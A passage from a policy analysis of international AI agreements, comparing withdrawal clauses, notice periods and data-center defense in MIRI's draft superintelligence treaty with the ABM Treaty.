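Rivals could defend data centers jointly by sharing warnings about terrorists or running the air defenses at declared sites together. A rival that helped operate the defenses would know how to get past them, so it could still threaten the site. But the people it sent could also spy on the site. Rivals may also disagree about which outsiders are dangerous. China might gladly help against an anti-technology extremist but be much less willing to help against a government friendly to Beijing. The US and Russia never agreed on Putin's offer of a radar in Azerbaijan, even though they could at least discuss the threat from Iran.

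If a bunker takes two years to build and construction can't begin until the notice expires, extending the notice period from six months to one year would give the rival three years to respond instead of two and a half. The extra time is useful, but it helps less against dispersal, because moving chips into existing buildings may take only months. Longer notice also pushes a worried government to leave early, as the landmine withdrawals showed, and a party that was actually under attack might ignore the waiting period.

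The first remedy is the best of these against terrorists. It burdens the rival very little and removes the most sympathetic reason for leaving the agreement. None of the remedies works well against a small state with weapons nearly as good as the rival's, and an agreement that relied on them for that would probably fail the first time such a state attacked.

### The exit clause in MIRI's draft treaty

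Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for a different purpose, which is to halt the development of superintelligence, with inspectors in the data centers and force as a last resort. But it is one of the few AI proposals with a full withdrawal article, and the wording comes almost directly from the ABM Treaty. Its Article XV lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject endanger the party's supreme interests.

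Under that wording, a government could cite terrorists or a small state, and it would judge the events for itself, as the United States did in 2001. An attack on a data center would be at least as closely related to the draft's subject matter as a North Korean missile was to missile defense, because the draft gathers AI chips into declared facilities. This makes the chips easier to inspect but also easier for an attacker to find.

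The draft requires 12 months' notice instead of the ABM Treaty's six, but it is more permissive in one way because it doesn't require the departing party to say what the extraordinary events were. The American notice of 2001 was vague, but it gave reasons that Russia could call unconvincing. Adding the ABM Treaty's requirement to the draft would have no drawback.

The draft makes up for this by making withdrawal nearly useless. During the 12 months, the departing state must either move its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place outside its territory approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. A government that left to protect its chips from terrorists would therefore have to give them up. After the withdrawal, the remaining parties could still take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, if they had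 credible evidence that the former member was trying to build superintelligence.

So the clause would let a state cite an outside threat as grounds for withdrawal but remove most of the reason for doing so. This is a clever answer to pretexts, since a state would gain nothing by leaving, whether or not its fear of terrorists was sincere. A state with a sincere fear would have to seek better protection from inside the agreement. It could recommend an amendment, but the Executive Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto the other's request, as each party could under the ABM Treaty.

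An AI power that left might refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. If the United States or China left and refused to give anything up, the other would have to accept it or attack. A bunker that the departing state had dug during its 12 months, supposedly to guard against terrorists, would then be very useful against Protective Actions.

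The draft has stricter rules about pretexts for attacking than for leaving. A state that takes a Protective Action must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. An exposure agreement could similarly require a party that wants to harden a site to name the attacker, list what it will build and say when it will take it down. That would address Russia's complaint about the missile defenses that the United States kept building in Europe after the Iran nuclear deal. The requirement would work for jammers and nets, which a crew can remove in a day. A finished bunker is much harder to undo, and a promise to abandon it once the terrorists are gone would give other parties little reassurance.
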